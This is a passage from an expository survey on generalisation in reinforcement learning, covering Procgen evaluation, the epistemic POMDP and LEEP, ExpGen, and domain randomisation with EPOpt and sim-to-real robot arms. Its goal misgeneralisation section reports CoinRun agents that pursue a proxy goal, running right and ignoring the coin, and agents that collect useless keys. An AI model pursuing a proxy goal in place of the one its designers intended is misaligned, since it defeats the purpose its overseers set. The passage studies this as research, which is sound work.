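The paper's main conclusion is that general-purpose algorithms generalised better than specialised ones. This holds overall but not for EPOpt with PPO, and it applies to 2018 implementations with small networks. The drop in performance from interpolation to extrapolation is better supported, since it appears in the averages for all six algorithms in the table.

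### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also fail in a new scenario while keeping its skills. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels, with the coin always in its usual place at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

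Langosco and colleagues call this **goal misgeneralisation**. The agent remains capable in the new scenario but acts as if it had a different goal from the one the designers rewarded. "Goal" here describes behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues state that their definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally. They add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new scenario, since otherwise the failure is an ordinary lack of skill.

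More training on the same levels could not have solved the problem. Suppose one reward function pays 10 points for touching the coin, and another pays 10 points for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels these two events coincide, so every policy $\pi$ earns the same return under both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_{\text{train}}}\left[G_{\text{coin}}(\pi, c)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_{\text{train}}}\left[G_{\text{end}}(\pi, c)\right].$$

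The learning algorithm receives only the rewards, which would have been the same whether the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin or the end of the level. An agent that heads for either one earns full reward. Which behaviour emerges depends on what the network learns more easily, and moving right seems easier to learn than recognising a coin. A standard test on unseen levels would not have revealed the problem, because the coin is at the end of those levels too.

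Even when a test moves the coin, an agent may collect it without seeking it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59% of them, but a crude policy that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%, because the coin often lies on the way. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their replication, and the agent's reward hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues found a slightly larger effect, as their agents missed the coin less often than an agent blind to it would have.

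To find out what the agents had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues let them pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agents kept moving right and went through it all 114 times they reached it. PPO also trains a second output, the critic, to estimate the value function. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The policy had therefore learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to value being near the wall.

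Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in a level. But in mazes, agents trained with a piece of cheese near the top-right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

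It is a little surprising that 2% was enough, because an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 2% of the available return on such a training set, and less if it sometimes hits the coin by accident. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that if a share $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguishes the two goals, and returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy with the wrong goal can come within $\alpha$ of the best average return. Training that stops within that margin may therefore end with the wrong policy, which is one argument for choosing training levels by regret.

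Training with a short time limit can produce the same kind of failure. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent earns points for apples and loses them when monsters catch it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so shields are useful then. An agent trained on 25-step episodes and tested on 200-step episodes often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

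In another game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were now useless.

### What a test score leaves out

Seeds provide an almost endless supply of test levels, but the seed numbers are arbitrary, so level 201 need not resemble level 200 any more than it resembles level 9,000. A test that only draws new seeds therefore can't separate interpolation from extrapolation, or show which kind of change caused a failure. Researchers found the problem in CoinRun by altering the generator to control one parameter, the position of the coin.

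With explicit parameters, a researcher can map where a policy works and where it fails, but the parameters cover only the changes somebody thought of. A good benchmark would use both seeds for variety and separate controls for the parameters that matter most.

An average over test levels can also hide complete failures. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports results level by level for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. One method solved one unseen level in every attempt and a second in 46% of attempts, but never solved two others.

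Retraining the same agent with a different random seed can also change the result a great deal. In the study by Packer and colleagues, PPO's 32% for interpolation on the pendulum is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, so some runs must have done well while others failed almost completely. Most experiments in this section used three to five runs, which is enough to establish a large effect, such as the CoinRun curve, but not to rank two methods with similar scores.

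### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

Procgen is still in regular use. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) uses its standard set of 200 levels to test whether a network generalises better if it learns to ignore irrelevant relations between objects. Researchers also use newer generators, described in *DiscoGen* (2026), that build grid worlds, physical simulations and three-dimensional worlds.

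Recent papers use the Procgen benchmark in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on easy levels 0 to 199 and tests from level 200 onwards. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on the same 200 levels but tests on all the easy levels, which are so numerous that including the training levels makes little difference. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses 500 hard levels and reports only four of the 16 games. The Procgen scores in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) come from the 200 training levels, so they measure learning rather than generalisation.

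Tests also differ in how they choose actions from a trained policy. A PPO policy gives each action a probability, and a tester can either sample from those probabilities or always take the most probable action. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tried both methods with the same trained agents on eight of the games and compared the results with purely random play on the same levels.

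In Miner, random play scored 1.2 on unseen levels. The agents scored 5.9 when they drew their actions at random from their own probabilities, and 0.6 when they always took the most probable action. This may be because an agent that always takes the most probable action can repeat a failing move forever, while some randomness eventually gets it unstuck. In Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action worked better, so one kind of score can't simply be converted into the other. Keshari also examined the code behind 11 earlier projects that tested agents on unseen Procgen levels. All of them drew actions at random for agents of this type, and nine did so without an explicit setting in the test code.

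Comparing agents with random play also helps to interpret the generalisation gap. Keshari trained agents for 25 million steps on 200 levels of Heist, a maze game that awards 10 points for success and nothing otherwise. The agents averaged 6.9 on the training levels, compared with 3.5 for random play. On unseen levels they averaged 3.0, compared with 3.2 for random play, a difference well within the margin of error.

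Those agents had clearly learned to play the training levels, but there was no sign that this helped them on new ones. Keshari's training setup was weaker than the standard one in some respects, which could account for part of the lack of improvement on new levels. However, the curve that Cobbe and colleagues published for Heist in 2020 ends, by Keshari's reading, at about 2 points on unseen levels, which is also no better than random play.

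## Why good training behaviour can be the wrong behaviour in a new scenario

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the policy with the highest return in the training scenarios may be the wrong policy for new ones, even if both sets of scenarios come from the same distribution. This problem is separate from overfitting, they argue, and learning more general features can't fix it alone. When an agent masters 200 levels of Heist but plays new ones no better than chance, overfitting may therefore be only part of the explanation.

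Their example is a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the window of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that marks the otters' enclosure unambiguously. With enough practice, the robot reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so a standard algorithm learns to rely on the map instead of peeking. But the robot will misread some maps in new zoos, and if it reads only 80% of them correctly, it would do better to peek.

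Training in more zoos would improve the robot's map reading, and once its accuracy rose above 95%, using the map would become the better choice. The right behaviour in a new zoo therefore depends on both the zoo and how much the robot has learned.

### How a fully visible task becomes partly hidden

A limited set of training scenarios is consistent with many possible worlds, where a "world" is a complete account of how every scenario behaves, including those the agent has never met. For example, two worlds can be identical in all the training zoos but differ in what a symbol on the next map means.

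At test time the agent can't observe which of these worlds it is in, so the task is in effect a POMDP, as it is when the context is hidden. The best policy for a POMDP generally needs memory, because what happens early in an episode is evidence about the hidden fact. The best policy without memory may have to choose some actions at random.

This problem can arise even when no sensor is missing. The zoo map shows exactly where the otters are, but only to somebody who can read it. In *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, Rahme (2022) distinguishes this from the case of a robot that cannot measure friction. The robot lacks the value of a scenario parameter, whereas the zookeeper can see the parameter but doesn't know what follows from it.

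Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem the **epistemic POMDP** ("epistemic" means "concerning knowledge"). Let $D$ be everything the agent experienced in training. A **prior** $P(M)$ gives the probability of each possible world $M$ before training, and the **posterior** $P(M \mid D)$ gives its probability afterwards. Each episode takes place in a single world, drawn at random from the posterior. The full state is the pair $(M, s)$, but the agent observes only $s$.

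Write $J_M(\pi)$ for the expected test return of policy $\pi$ if the world is $M$, and $J_{\text{po}}(\pi)$ for its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. The central proposition is that

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right],$$

and that this equals the expected test return, given the training evidence, if the prior is well specified. "Well specified" means that the real world is itself a draw from the prior. The proof takes two lines, because the definition of the epistemic POMDP already builds the equality in. Its value is that known results about POMDPs become results about generalisation.

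### Guessing until the answer is right

Supervised learning involves the same uncertainty but doesn't have the same problem. Ghosh and colleagues explain why using a task that is almost ordinary image classification. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and must guess again for the same picture.

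Suppose that, after training, the agent sees an unfamiliar picture that is a shirt with probability 0.64 or a coat with probability 0.36. If it had only one guess, "shirt" would be best. With repeated guesses and no discounting, the best policy is to eliminate wrong answers by trying "shirt" first and "coat" second. This policy makes one mistake in 36% of cases, so with a penalty of 1 per mistake it loses 0.36 on average. A policy that keeps guessing "shirt" also succeeds immediately in 64% of cases, but in the other 36% it never succeeds.

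A policy without memory can't eliminate anything, because the picture looks the same after a mistake as before it. The best it can do is choose at random with well-chosen probabilities. Let $p_y$ be the probability that label $y$ is correct, and $\pi_y$ the probability that the policy guesses it. If $y$ is correct, the policy needs $1/\pi_y$ guesses on average, and all but the last are wrong. The average loss is therefore

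$$L(\pi) = \sum_y p_y\left(\frac{1}{\pi_y} - 1\right) = \sum_y \frac{p_y}{\pi_y} - 1.$$

To minimise this while keeping the guessing probabilities summed to 1, add $\lambda\left(\sum_y \pi_y - 1\right)$ and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi_y$ to zero. This gives $p_y/\pi_y^2 = \lambda$ for every label, and so

$$\pi_y = \frac{\sqrt{p_y}}{\sum_{y'} \sqrt{p_{y'}}}, \qquad L_{\min} = \Big(\sum_y \sqrt{p_y}\Big)^2 - 1.$$

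The square roots of 0.64 and 0.36 are 0.8 and 0.6, so the policy should guess "shirt" four times in seven and "coat" three times in seven.

| Policy | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Elimination | 0.36 |
| Random, in proportion to the square roots | 0.96 |
| Random, with probabilities 0.64 and 0.36 | 1 |
| Random, with equal probabilities | 1 |
| Always "shirt" | Unlimited |

Randomness is far better than repeating a mistake, but it is a poor substitute for memory. Even ideal randomness loses more than twice as much as elimination.

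Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 such pictures, with a limit of 20 guesses per episode. They filled its memory in advance with every possible guess for every training picture, so a lack of exploration can't explain its poor results on new pictures. The trained agent chose one label for each picture and, if that label was wrong, repeated it until it ran out of guesses. On new pictures it did worse than a variant that guessed at random after its first mistake, and worse than an agent that eliminated labels it had already tried. All three performed equally well on the training pictures.

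Once the network's first guess is right for every training picture, what it would do after a wrong guess no longer affects its return, so training doesn't teach it what to do then.

### Why the best action can be wrong in every possible world

Working out the best action in each possible world and then combining the answers can fail to give a good policy. In a small example, there are two equally likely worlds, A and B, and three actions. "Stay" always earns 0. "Switch 1" earns 1 in A and −2 in B, and "switch 2" does the reverse. The best action is "switch 1" in A and "switch 2" in B. But each switch earns −0.5 on average, so the best policy without memory is always to stay, even though "stay" is not the best action in either world.

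The answer changes if the agent can observe and remember its rewards, because it can then try "switch 1" once and keep using whichever switch is rewarded. The trial loses 0.5 on average, and every later step earns 1. For the zookeeper, peeking is sensible even though it is inferior in every world, because it works without knowing how to read the map.

A policy that is optimal in nearly every world can still do badly on average. Suppose "switch" earns 1 per step in 99% of worlds and −199 in the rest, while "stay" always earns 0. Always switching is optimal with probability 0.99, but it averages −1 per step, which is worse than the −0.5 from choosing between the two actions at random.

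Many algorithms already add some randomness, for instance through an **entropy bonus**, an extra reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. This helps in some tasks. In a one-guess version of the clothing task, it produces the square-root rule exactly if the designer sets the reward for each label to half the logarithm of its probability, but the designer must already know the probabilities to do this.

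Randomness generally has to appear at the right decisions. Suppose a tree has 20 successive choices between left and right. The goal is at the far left or the far right with equal probability, and every other ending sends the agent back to the top. The best memoryless policy chooses left or right with equal probability at the top and then keeps going the same way, so each attempt succeeds half the time. If the policy also takes the wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the 19 later choices, the chance of success per attempt falls to about 7%. A deterministic memoryless policy always ends in the same place, so it never reaches the goal in at least one of the two cases.

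### LEEP

Computing the posterior over worlds is infeasible for a game that the agent sees as images. Ghosh and colleagues therefore approximate it with an ensemble of policies, each trained on a different sample of the same levels. Their algorithm is called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP).

1. Draw levels at random from the training set, with replacement, to make several overlapping sets. The experiments used four. Each set stands for one world that the evidence allows.
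2. Train a separate policy on each set with PPO.
3. Combine the policies. For each action, take the highest probability that any of them gives it, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}.$$

4. During training, penalise each policy for differing from the combination. The loss for policy $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_i) = \mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}(\pi_i) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right],$$

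where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

5. At test time, act with the combined policy.

Suppose two policies choose between two actions, "left" and "right". If both give "left" a probability of 0.9, so does the combined policy. If one gives "left" 0.9 and the other gives "right" 0.9, the combined policy chooses each action half the time. Randomness therefore appears mainly where the policies disagree. Taking the maximum also keeps an action available when only one policy favours it.

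The penalty has a theoretical justification. If every policy does well on its own set and the combination imitates all of them closely, the combination must do well on average across the sets. The proof requires a penalty that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99. The experiments used $\alpha = 1$, so the theory motivates the algorithm but doesn't guarantee its performance.

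LEEP's policies have no memory, so the method can learn where to act randomly but not how to use a process of elimination. Rahme gives the average scores on unseen Procgen levels after 25 million steps of training on the standard 200 levels. The middle column is for PPO with memory, in which a recurrent network learns to identify the current training level from the episode so far and passes its output to the policy.

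| Game | PPO | PPO with memory | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 | 5.25 | 6.53 |
| Heist | 2.84 | 2.83 | 3.73 |
| BigFish | 3.89 | 2.74 | 4.16 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.69 |

LEEP's advantage is clear in Maze and fairly clear in Heist. The original paper also reports an advantage in Dodgeball, but there was none at this point in training. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on unseen levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from, a decline that LEEP avoided.

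In further runs on Maze, LEEP scored 5.78 without the penalty for disagreement, so about half of its gain over PPO came from using an ensemble and half from the penalty. A penalty 100 times stronger than the standard one removed most of the gain. An ensemble of eight policies scored 6.91, slightly more than an ensemble of four.

The middle column of the table shows that adding memory isn't enough to put the theory into practice. The recurrent network identified the training level with over 99% accuracy, but this didn't help on new levels. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* when they hid the walls and goal of a maze, so that the agent saw only its own position. An agent with memory solved 85% of its 128 training mazes, apparently by recognising which one it was in, but did no better than a random policy in new mazes. Memory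 helps in a new scenario only if training rewards the agent for using it to recover from uncertainty.

### Later tests of the idea

Zisselman and colleagues also ran LEEP on all 16 Procgen games, using the original code and ten runs per game. LEEP beat PPO on unseen levels in three games (Maze, Heist and BigFish) and scored lower in the other 13, sometimes by a wide margin. In Miner, it scored 1.1 against PPO's 7.8.

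These large failures are failures to learn the training levels rather than failures to generalise. On Miner's training levels, LEEP scored only 1.9 while PPO scored 11.3, and doubling the amount of training didn't help. Part of the cause may be that LEEP's four policies split the experience that PPO gives to one. The result is stronger evidence against LEEP as a general-purpose algorithm than against the argument behind it.

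Zisselman and colleagues accepted the argument and changed what the agent does when it is uncertain. Their method, ExpGen, trains ten ordinary policies and a separate exploration policy with memory, which is rewarded only for visiting as many different states as possible. At test time, the agent takes an action if enough of the ten policies agree on it. If too few agree, it follows the exploration policy for a random number of steps, which may bring it to a state where they agree again.

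| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| BossFight | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |

After training on 200 mazes, the exploring policy scored only 1.7% lower on new mazes than on the training mazes, whereas a policy trained to reach the goal scored 38.8% lower. The exploring policy generalised better because a good way of exploring one maze works in most others, unlike the route to its goal.

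The agent's response to uncertainty also matters. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced ExpGen's exploring policy with random actions, the score in Maze fell to 6.2, about the same as LEEP's. But ExpGen's gains are concentrated in a few games, and for each game the researchers separately set how many policies had to agree. The number was 8 out of 10 in Heist but only 1 or 2 in most games, which leaves little room for exploration.

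The argument also applies to offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Methods for this are usually conservative, meaning they penalise actions that the data don't cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares a conservative agent with one that averages over the possible worlds. Each agent chooses between two slot machines, and the data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently conservative agent plays the first machine forever. The averaging agent tries the second machine briefly and then keeps the better one, so it loses a little if the second machine is worse but gains a lot if it is better.

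They then built a full algorithm on this principle. An ensemble of learned simulators represents the possible worlds, and a policy with memory trains in all of them. On 33 standard datasets, it performed about as well as the leading conservative methods, and it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor. It needed long simulated episodes, often 64 to 512 steps, to keep the value estimates from becoming too high. These tests concern gaps in the data about one environment, so they support the principle but do not measure how well a policy handles new scenario parameters.

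Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the case to any policy that will continue adapting after training. They argue that such a policy should have memory, keep uncertain actions available and be able to correct its mistakes. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models that solve problems in steps. If four answers are equally likely, a fixed policy is right a quarter of the time, but a policy that responds to feedback can try each answer in turn.

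### When the argument loses its force

With enough training scenarios, few possible worlds remain consistent with what the agent has seen, and the problem largely disappears. For example, after training on 16,000 levels, the deeper CoinRun network hardly ever failed on unseen levels, so memory or randomness could improve it only a little.

The argument also makes no practical difference if one policy is optimal in every possible world, since the agent then doesn't need to find out which world it is in. Even when the best policy differs between worlds, memory helps only if the agent can recover from some mistakes, as the example of the pole with crossed wires illustrated. The guessing task is ideal for this because each error loses one point and rules out one answer. Zisselman and colleagues note that exploring at test time can be dangerous where a wrong action leads to disaster.

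The dependence on a prior is harder to deal with. The proposition equates return in the epistemic POMDP with expected test return only if the prior describes the real range of worlds, and in practice nobody writes such a prior down. LEEP resamples the training levels instead, but resampling can't produce a possibility that none of them contains. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, it is also there in every resampled set. All four policies may then agree on running right, and their agreement will look like certainty.

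### When a shared policy exists but is hard to find

If a single policy suits every scenario, the learner doesn't need to identify the scenario, but it still has to find that policy. Malik and colleagues give worst-case results on how hard this is. They distinguish two conditions, and whether their guarantee applies depends on which one holds.

Let $V_c^s(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ in scenario $c$, and let $s_0$ be the starting state. Under both conditions, the scenarios share their states and actions, rewards differ by at most $\xi_r$ and transition probabilities by at most $\xi_{tr}$. **Weak proximity** adds that one policy $\pi^*$ is within $\alpha$ of the best possible return from the start of every scenario:

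$$V_c^{s_0}(\pi^*) \ge \max_{\pi} V_c^{s_0}(\pi) - \alpha \quad \text{for every } c.$$

**Strong proximity** requires the same inequality from every state $s$, not just from $s_0$. If several delivery scenarios share a best route from the depot, they satisfy weak proximity. But if the drone strays from that route, the best way to continue may still differ between scenarios. Strong proximity rules this out.

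The earlier threshold of about $1/H$ for harmless differences holds because a policy's returns in two scenarios differ by at most $H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$ over an episode of $H$ steps. With 50 steps and identical transitions, a reward difference of 0.0002 per step changes the return by at most 0.01. A difference of 0.02 per step can change it by as much as 1, the entire range of possible returns in that setting.

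Weak proximity isn't enough at that second level of difference. The learner needs the exponential number of queries described earlier even if it only has to come within 0.25 of the best average return and can start the simulator in any state. The same holds if the rewards are identical and the transitions differ slightly. Meta-learning doesn't avoid the problem, because in these families an algorithm that solves new scenarios much faster than learning from scratch must already have made exponentially many queries in training.

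The efficient algorithm for scenarios with the same deterministic transitions relies on strong proximity. It builds a fixed sequence of actions, one step at a time. At each step it samples many scenarios, tries each action in each of them, and determines how much reward an optimal policy could collect from there on. It then keeps the action with the highest average reward across the scenarios.

This average can be misleading under weak proximity, because each scenario may have a different best continuation and no single policy can follow them all. Under strong proximity, one policy comes close to the best continuation in every scenario. The rewards can still differ by any amount, so shared good decisions matter rather than similar rewards.

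"Efficient" here means that the cost doesn't grow exponentially. The number of scenarios sampled at each step is

$$n = \frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2H|A|}{\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the sampling error allowed and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. For 50 steps, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 2 million. The guarantee also loses up to $3\alpha H$ of return. If the shared policy is within 0.01 of the best, that loss can reach 1.5 over 50 steps, which exceeds the whole range and makes the guarantee empty. The shared policy has to be almost exactly optimal.

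Malik and colleagues suggest that the result might extend to scenarios that look different if a known mapping translated them into the same states, as when road signs in two countries look different but mean the same thing. Engineers rarely have such a mapping in advance and usually have to learn it from data, and the exponential lower bound applies to that learning too.

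## Training on randomised parameters

Domain randomisation changes the training scenarios without changing the learning algorithm. Each episode uses a newly drawn scenario, so the agent cannot memorise a fixed list of levels. How well the policy generalises depends on which scenarios the designer includes and on how much performance a single policy loses by having to suit them all.

### The objective and the training loop

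Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution from which the designer draws the context $c$. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return over those draws:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \rho}\left[G(\pi, c)\right].$$

For the pole on a cart, the loop is as follows.

1. Draw a pole length, a cart mass and a push strength from $\rho$.
2. Set the simulator to these values and run one episode with the current policy. The values stay fixed until the episode ends.
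3. Update the network's weights with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO.
4. Draw new values and repeat.

In practice, the program usually runs a batch of episodes, each with its own draw, before every update.

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, traces training on randomised parameters to 1995, when researchers added random noise to a robot's sensors and motors during learning. This was arguably the first time that a behaviour learned in simulation worked on a real robot. Recent methods change the simulator's physical parameters directly.

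The designer has to decide which parameters to vary, over what ranges and with what probabilities. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm in simulation while varying 95 parameters. They varied each link's mass between a quarter and four times its standard value. If every value in this range were equally likely, 80% of the sampled masses would be above standard. They therefore sampled masses uniformly on a logarithmic scale, which makes halving a mass as likely as doubling it.

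The designer must also decide whether parameters should vary together. Peng and colleagues drew each one separately, so a link at a quarter of its standard mass could sit next to one at four times its standard mass. Separate draws also make some plausible errors rare in training. The real arm may be heavier throughout than its specification, but all seven simulated links will be above their standard mass in only 1 episode in 128. A designer who expects this kind of error can draw one multiplier for the whole arm and smaller adjustments for each link.

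### The cost of compromise

Suppose a policy has a single setting $\theta$, such as how hard to push, and each scenario has an ideal setting $\xi$. The loss is $(\theta - \xi)^2$. If $\xi$ is uniform over a range of width $w$ with midpoint $m$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\theta - \xi)^2\right] = (\theta - m)^2 + \frac{w^2}{12}.$$

The best choice is $\theta = m$, which removes the first term. The second term is the variance of $\xi$, and no choice of $\theta$ can reduce it. The average loss is therefore at least 3 for a range of width 6 and at least 12 for a range of width 12, so doubling the width quadruples this minimum. The loss at either end of the range is $w^2/4$, three times the average.

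This calculation holds for a policy that can't tell the scenarios apart. A policy that observes or infers $\xi$ could set $\theta = \xi$ in each scenario and lose nothing, however wide the range.

Real tasks can also tolerate errors that a squared loss would penalise. If one way of pushing the cart keeps poles of every length in a moderate range upright for all 500 steps, varying the length within that range doesn't lower the score. Packer and colleagues' tests showed only a small drop in performance under moderate variation, which is consistent with this.

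### Average-case and worst-case training

Now suppose that $\xi$ is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The setting with the lowest average loss is the mean, $\theta = 1$. It loses only 1 in the common scenario but 81 in the rare one. Worst-case training, also called robust training, instead maximises the return in the least favourable scenario:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{c}\ G(\pi, c).$$

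Minimising the largest loss gives $\theta = 5$, which has a loss of 25 in both scenarios. The largest loss falls from 81 to 25, but the average loss rises from 9 to 25. This choice of $\theta$ does not depend on the scenarios' probabilities. It would still be 5 if the rare scenario had a probability of one in a million, so a single unrealistic scenario at the edge of a range can determine the whole policy.

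EPOpt, the algorithm that Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) introduced in *EPOpt*, lies between these two objectives. It maximises the average return over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of scenarios, a quantity known as the conditional value at risk:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \rho}\left[G(\pi, c) \mid G(\pi, c) \le y_\epsilon\right],$$

where $y_\epsilon$ is the return that a fraction $\epsilon$ of scenarios fall at or below. With $\epsilon = 1$ this is ordinary domain randomisation, and as $\epsilon$ shrinks it approaches worst-case training.

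In the example, the worst half of the episodes contains all the rare ones and some of the common ones. The rare episodes make up a fifth of that half, and the best setting for this mixture is $\theta = 2$.

| Training uses | Setting | Loss, common scenario | Loss, rare scenario | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| Worst half | 2 | 4 | 64 | 10 |
| Worst fifth or less | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

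Rajeswaran and colleagues drew 240 scenarios for each update and ran one episode in each. They set $\epsilon = 0.1$, so the algorithm updated the policy from only the 24 episodes with the lowest returns. Training on only these episodes from the start made learning unstable, because the policy needs some good episodes to learn from. So they trained on all the episodes at first and switched to the worst ones later.

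A policy may get a low return because it handles the scenario badly, because the episode had an unlucky start, or because the scenario is hard for any policy. EPOpt can't distinguish these cases, which is one reason to select scenarios by regret instead.

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested EPOpt on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Policies trained with a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained with EPOpt on masses from 3 to 9 succeeded across almost all of that range, with almost no loss of performance at any mass. When four parameters varied, a policy trained on the worst tenth of episodes coped with more combinations of mass and friction than one trained on all episodes. Smaller values of $\epsilon$ made the returns more consistent but slightly lowered their average. Packer and colleagues later found that EPOpt helped PPO but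 usually failed with A2C, which suggests that these benefits depend on the underlying algorithm.

### A robot arm trained in simulation

Peng and colleagues' experiment became a standard reference for domain randomisation because they tested the policies on a real robot. The arm had to push a puck to a random target on a table. The reward was 0 when the puck was within 7 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise, so a failed attempt provided little guidance. The algorithm therefore replayed many episodes with a different target, such as where the puck had ended up, so that it could learn from failed attempts as if they had succeeded.

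Training used about 100 million simulated steps and took around eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores. Peng and colleagues did little to calibrate the simulator, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently when given the same commands. They compared four kinds of policy without training any of them further on the real arm.

| Policy | Success in varied simulations | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
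|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomised, given the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised, current state only | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomised, current state only | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation clearly helped, since the last two rows differ only in whether the parameters varied during training, and success rose from 0 of 10 trials to 8 of 12 when they did. The benefit of memory is less certain on the real arm, where the difference between 8 of 12 without memory and 25 of 28 with it could be due to chance, although memory also gave the best results in simulation.

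The researchers then repeated the training, removing one source of variation at a time. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 64% with fixed link masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed delay between actions and 25% without sensor noise. The last two changes reduced success the most, although delay and noise fluctuate within an episode and so aren't strictly scenario parameters.

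Peng and colleagues also attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid. The policy with memory still succeeded in 91% of attempts.

### When simulated training transfers to reality

Chen, Hu and Jin (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, analyse why a policy can work on a machine it never trained on. They treat the simulator as a set of MDPs with adjustable parameters, and the real world as a setting that the designer doesn't know. They define the "sim-to-real gap" as the trained policy's regret in the real world. They prove that this gap can be small without real-world training data, under conditions they describe as mild.

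A simple inequality gives part of the intuition. The best achievable return in each scenario is a fixed number, so maximising average return is the same as minimising average regret. Regret is never negative. If the real scenario $c^*$ has probability $\rho(c^*)$ in training, then

$$\text{regret in } c^* \ \le\ \frac{\text{average regret over } \rho}{\rho(c^*)}.$$

If a policy's regret averages 0.5 over ten equally likely scenarios, its regret in the real one is at most 5. The guarantee requires the real scenario to be among those in training and the average regret to be small. If the parameters vary continuously, any exact value has probability zero, so a useful bound also requires nearby scenarios to behave alike.

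Memory can make the average regret small even when the scenarios need different actions. In the earlier example, a policy without memory loses 3 per step when the range has width 6, or 300 over 100 steps. A policy that could identify $\xi$ after five steps would lose about 15 in total. Chen and colleagues use this connection in their proof by showing that if some algorithm can learn efficiently in any of the scenarios while acting, the best policy with memory can do at least as well on average, so its regret is also limited.

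Without memory, a satisfactory compromise may not exist. Take a system whose position changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + b\,u_t,$$

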